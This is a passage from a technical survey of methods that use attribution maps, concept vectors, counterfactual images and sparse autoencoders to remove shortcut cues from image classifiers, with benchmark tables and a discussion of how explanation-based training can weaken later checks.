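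A network's return to texture after further training on ordinary ImageNet pictures may be another example of the risk. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such a network still encodes shape well but that its last layer gives more weight to texture. However, the further training changes every layer, so the network may also learn new texture features.

Removing a cue from the features often removes useful information too, because the same features carry both, as with the malignant lesions. That loss may be acceptable if others will retrain the network on data that nobody has checked for the cue. If the last layer will stay fixed, the relevant test is whether changing the cue changes the output. A test of whether the features encode the cue can miss this, as in the OSCAR experiments on CelebA.

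## Does training against explanations remove the shortcut?

Another group of methods uses explanations to repair the network. If an attribution map suggests that a skin-lesion classifier relies on a coloured patch, developers can add a term to the training loss that penalises high attribution scores on the patch. Other methods use a concept vector, generated images or the network's internal units. Some of these repairs work well, but they make the result harder to check, because a network trained to produce maps that don't highlight the shortcut may do so even if it still relies on it.

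### Penalising gradients in a forbidden region

The method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, needs a mask for each image that marks what should not matter. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if input value $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

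Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the usual classification loss, the second penalises gradients inside the mask, and the third penalises large parameters. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of these two penalties.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which each digit has a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A standard network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in testing, compared with 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. Penalising gradients on the squares restored test accuracy to the level on ordinary MNIST.

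The method may not need many masks. In a toy dataset of 5-by-5-pixel images, a network could use either a rule about the corner pixels or a rule about the top row. With standard training, it always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made it switch to the top-row rule, and 50 masked images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included some of them.

When nobody knows what to mask, Ross and colleagues train a network, mask the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train another network with that mask. Repeating this gives several classifiers for an expert to choose from. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the ordinary accuracy, but in some cases the last networks began to use the squares again.

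The penalty applies only to the gradient at the training images, so it can miss a cue that the network relies on. In the earlier two-cue example, $F=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, both gradients are zero when both cues are fully present. If $x_2$ is the shortcut, the penalty on it is zero, even though the shortcut alone would produce the full class score.

### Colour and shape in the same pixels

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise a different kind of explanation. Contextual decomposition takes a group of pixels $S$ and splits the network's output into a part $\beta_S$ that comes from the group and a remainder. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), adds the following term to the classification loss:

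$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

where $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the user wants group $S$ of image $i$ to have, usually zero.

The CDEP paper tests its method on coloured digits. Each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test. A mask cannot separate a digit's colour from its shape, so CDEP is used here to penalise the contributions of single pixels, because one pixel can show a colour but only a group can form a shape. The paper compares CDEP with other methods, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The table gives average test accuracies over thirty runs.

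| Dataset | Standard training | Squared-gradient penalty | Expected-gradients penalty | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |

All three penalties worked when the cue occupied its own part of the image. On the coloured digits, the squared-gradient penalty had no effect. With the expected-gradients penalty, accuracy reached 10%, which is chance level, only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

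The two linear models from the section on colour and shape help explain this. Model A uses only colour and model B uses only shape, yet every squared gradient is 1 in both. A penalty on squared gradients therefore weakens the use of shape as much as the use of colour.

CDEP can favour shape if the network is nonlinear. For example, under the rule $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-2)$, where $m$ is the number of bright pixels in the middle column of a 3-by-3 image, a single pixel contributes nothing but a complete stroke scores 1. However, the same is true if $m$ is the number of red pixels anywhere in the image. The penalty discourages a network from reading colour from one pixel but not from counting coloured pixels, which may be one reason CDEP reached only 31%. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would solve this task easily, but they chose the task because the cue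 is known.

Training with CDEP on the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, some of which contain coloured patches, raised the AUC on test images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89. This is weak evidence that CDEP removed the shortcut, because a network trained without any patched images scored only 0.88, so the patches had done little measurable harm. The dataset also has no patched images of malignant lesions, where relying on the shortcut would be most dangerous.

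### Removing a direction from the activations

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that describe the cue by a concept activation vector instead of a mask, so they can also address cues without a location. Delzer and Bender explain how they work. The user labels which images contain the cue, $q=1$ or $q=0$, and takes their activations $a$ at one layer. One way to calculate the vector is

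$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}$$

For a cue that is either present or absent, this vector equals the difference between the average activations with and without it. All the images should come from the same class, or the vector would also contain core features that differ between classes.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a new layer that gives every image the same value along this direction. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $z$ the average activation of images without the cue, the layer computes

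$$a' = (I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z$$

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations as they are and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot h(a)\big]\cdot v\Big)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, $h(a)$ contains the class scores and $m$ assigns a weight to each class. P-ClArC thus removes one direction in which the network encodes the cue, while RR-ClArC reduces reliance on that direction and can leave the encoding in place.

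Both depend on an accurate vector. Suppose the core feature lies along $(1,0)$ and the cue along $(0,1)$, but the estimated cue vector is $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Projecting out this vector shortens a core difference of 1 to 0.8 and a cue difference of 1 only to 0.6. Much of the cue remains, and both differences now lie along the same line, so no later layer can separate them.

### Adding images in which only the cue changes

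Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. It has four steps.

1. An image generator changes each training image slightly until the network gives a different answer.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the true class has changed too.
3. If it has not, the generator must have changed something irrelevant to the label, so the image joins the training set with its original label.
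4. The network trains again on the enlarged set.

If a classifier for smiling faces relies on a watermark, for example, the generator may make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher then labels the new image "not smiling", which gives the classifier a counterexample to its shortcut. CFKD can work even if the original data contain no counterexamples, and it needs no group labels. But the teacher has to judge every generated image, and the generator has to produce realistic ones.

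### Editing and separating internal features

A sparse autoencoder can be used to edit a network without retraining it. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train one on the activations of the penultimate layer. They measure how strongly each of its units correlates with the cue, set the most correlated 1% to zero, and convert the result back into activations for the original output layer.

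They compared this with DFR, the last-layer retraining method. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Network and dataset | Original | DFR, 25 / 200 labels | Muted units, 25 / 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 52.8% / 58.9% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 83.3% / 83.6% |
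| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 50.3% |

Muting worked best for ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 71.6% to 83.0%. One group improved by 41.4 points, which accounts for about 10 of the 11 points gained on average, so the other groups did not lose accuracy overall. This is better evidence that the network relies less on the patch than a gain that came from answering "malignant" more often. Muting worked almost as well when only benign images had labels for the patch.

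The results for AlexNet were weaker, and DFR did better on Waterbirds with either number of labels. The test set has only 100 images per group, so a group's accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points. Ahsan and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed until they had muted more than 70% of the units. They interpret this as robustness, but the result doesn't show how specific the muted units are to the cue. Muting the same number of random units would help test this.

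Networks differ in how thoroughly they mix the cue with the core feature. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, fitted linear classifiers for Waterbirds to the features of networks pretrained on other images. They used integrated gradients to measure whether each neuron responded more to the bird or to the background, and kept only the neurons most focused on the bird.

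They also trained a linear autoencoder to split the features into three parts. One part predicts the bird, another predicts the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the features. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the bird and background parts. They trained the autoencoder on data with all four groups equally represented, because bird and background would otherwise be correlated. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

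| Features for the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All original features | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons most focused on the bird | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7% |
| Bird part, reduced to 20 principal components | 81.7% |
| Original features, classifier fitted to balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

Selecting neurons recovered only about a third of the possible gain, even with exact masks of the birds. A linear transformation recovered nearly all of it, so in this network the cue and the core feature are mixed across neurons but largely separable. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, selecting neurons worsened the results, but the autoencoder still helped.

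The 81.7% also bears on whether a network should encode a cue at all. The classifier behind this figure learned from the original biased training set, but with most of the background information gone from its features, it performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

### A comparison with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs under difficult conditions. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one known cue.

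| Dataset | Core feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

All the datasets except Follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric versions, one class was split evenly between the cue's two values, while 98% of the other class had the same value, which left one minority group. Follicles kept its natural, weaker correlation.

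For each version, they trained a ResNet-18 in the standard way and applied every repair to that same network. On symmetric Squares, the original network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images but 51.1% on a balanced test set. The next table shows average group accuracy, the mean accuracy across the four groups, with true group labels given to the methods that need them.

| Dataset | Original | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
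|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
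| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Explanation-based methods did better overall, and CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine cases. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether a generated tissue image is realistic takes medical expertise.

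Apart from noise and the position of the square, Squares images differ only in the brightness of the background and of the small square, so Delzer and Bender could also test directly how much the network relied on each. They varied the two values independently and plotted the network's answers. In the symmetric version, the original network's answers depended almost entirely on the background. After CFKD they depended almost entirely on the small square, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC achieved only part of this change.

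The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. A human expert could provide similar information, but would have to judge about 4,000 generated images for a dataset of 1,000. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, whereas its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on new ones. In every dataset except Follicles it had only 32 images, and the original network usually classified these perfectly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them.

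### Noisy labels and unreliable model selection

Group labels are often unavailable in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It gave nearly perfect labels for Squares but none of usable quality for CelebA Blond. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images it assigned to one minority group belonged there. On Camelyon17, it picked up a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to outline the clusters by hand, knowing which cue to look for.

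The following table compares average group accuracy with true labels and with SpRAy labels, in that order.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% |
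| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons, but label noise cannot explain all the differences. The two sets of labels for symmetric Squares were almost identical, yet RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with the SpRAy labels. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this variation to model selection. They tried many settings for each ClArC method and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images.

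With two validation images in a minority group, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5. Suppose a poor network has a 30% chance of classifying each minority image correctly. In a symmetric dataset, which has two minority groups, it gets all four minority images right with probability $0.3^4\approx0.8\%$. If the results were independent, a search over 500 settings that each produced such a network would yield about four with perfect minority scores by luck.

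The experiments show the same problem. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best on the test set when applied at layer 6, but best on the validation images when applied at layer 1. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy labels, one of the 20 top-ranked RR-ClArC networks performed about as well on the test set as the best network with true labels, but it ranked twelfth in validation. The concept vector was therefore good enough, and the mislabelled validation images were the main problem. DFR and Group DRO were less affected because they have fewer settings to choose.

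Ross and colleagues had noticed that if the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set, choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy tends to give a weak penalty. They recommend setting $\lambda_1$ so that the classification loss and the penalty are about equal in size, which requires no counterexamples.

### When the map becomes a training target

An attribution map provides some independent evidence about a network that was not trained on it. Once the map is part of the training objective, training can improve the map either by reducing the network's reliance on the shortcut or by changing the map while that reliance remains.

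Suppose pixel $a$ lies on a coloured patch, inside the mask, and pixel $b$ lies on a faint edge of the patch that the mask misses. In real images the two always have the same brightness. Consider a network that computes

$$F=a+k\,(b-a)$$

For every real image, $F$ doesn't depend on $k$, but its gradient is $1-k$ for pixel $a$ and $k$ for pixel $b$. A penalty on gradients inside the mask pushes $k$ towards 1. This leaves the masked area of the map blank, although the network still relies on the patch as much as before.

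*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows how someone can use the same kind of freedom to manipulate explanations deliberately. Real images vary in only some of the possible directions, and training does not determine how the network responds in the others. Someone can therefore change those responses, and with them the explanations, while keeping the network's answers on real data. For example, a bank could use a classifier that relies mainly on an applicant's gender but whose explanations point only to financial features. The paper supports its claim with theory and with experiments on several explanation methods, architectures and datasets.

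*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) alters trained networks so that their Grad-CAM maps change while their accuracy stays about the same. The method also worked on an adversarially trained network. The paper raises the objection that altering a network this way might also change how it makes its predictions. Stable accuracy does not rule this out, because two networks can be equally accurate but make their predictions differently.

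Changing the image can also manipulate the explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that altered the maps at will but left the network's output almost constant. In one example, they made the map display a sentence stating that it had been manipulated.

These studies deliberately made explanations misleading, so they do not show how often an ordinary penalty removes a shortcut from the attribution map but not from the network. This can happen, as it did with Stammer and colleagues' grey cube, which lay inside the mask of relevant objects.

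Each repair makes a different test less independent.

| Repair | What training or editing targets | Test that becomes less informative |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons | Gradients inside the mask | Gradient maps |
| CDEP | Contributions of chosen pixel groups | Contextual decomposition of the same groups |
| RR-ClArC | Sensitivity along a concept vector | TCAV with the same vector |
| CFKD | Answers on generated images | New images from the same generator |
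| Sparse-autoencoder editing | Units correlated with the cue | Activity of the same units |

An attribution method not used in training is a better check. Rieger and colleagues penalised contextual decomposition scores during training, then inspected the repaired skin-lesion network with Grad-CAM, which also gave the patches less weight. This evidence is useful but limited, since different attribution methods applied to the same network can share errors.

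Changing the cue in held-out images tests reliance directly, but the change has to include the whole cue. In the two-pixel example, altering only pixel $a$ would not affect the output when $k=1$, so the network would look repaired. Removing the complete patch, including its faint edge, would reveal the reliance. After CFKD, the edits should come from a different generator or from a person.

Accuracy on images that break the correlation is also independent of the maps, provided that those images were not used in training or model selection. A precise estimate also requires enough images per group. For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 28 percentage points with two images per group, as in Delzer and Bender's validation sets, and 2 points with 400 per group, as in their Squares test set.
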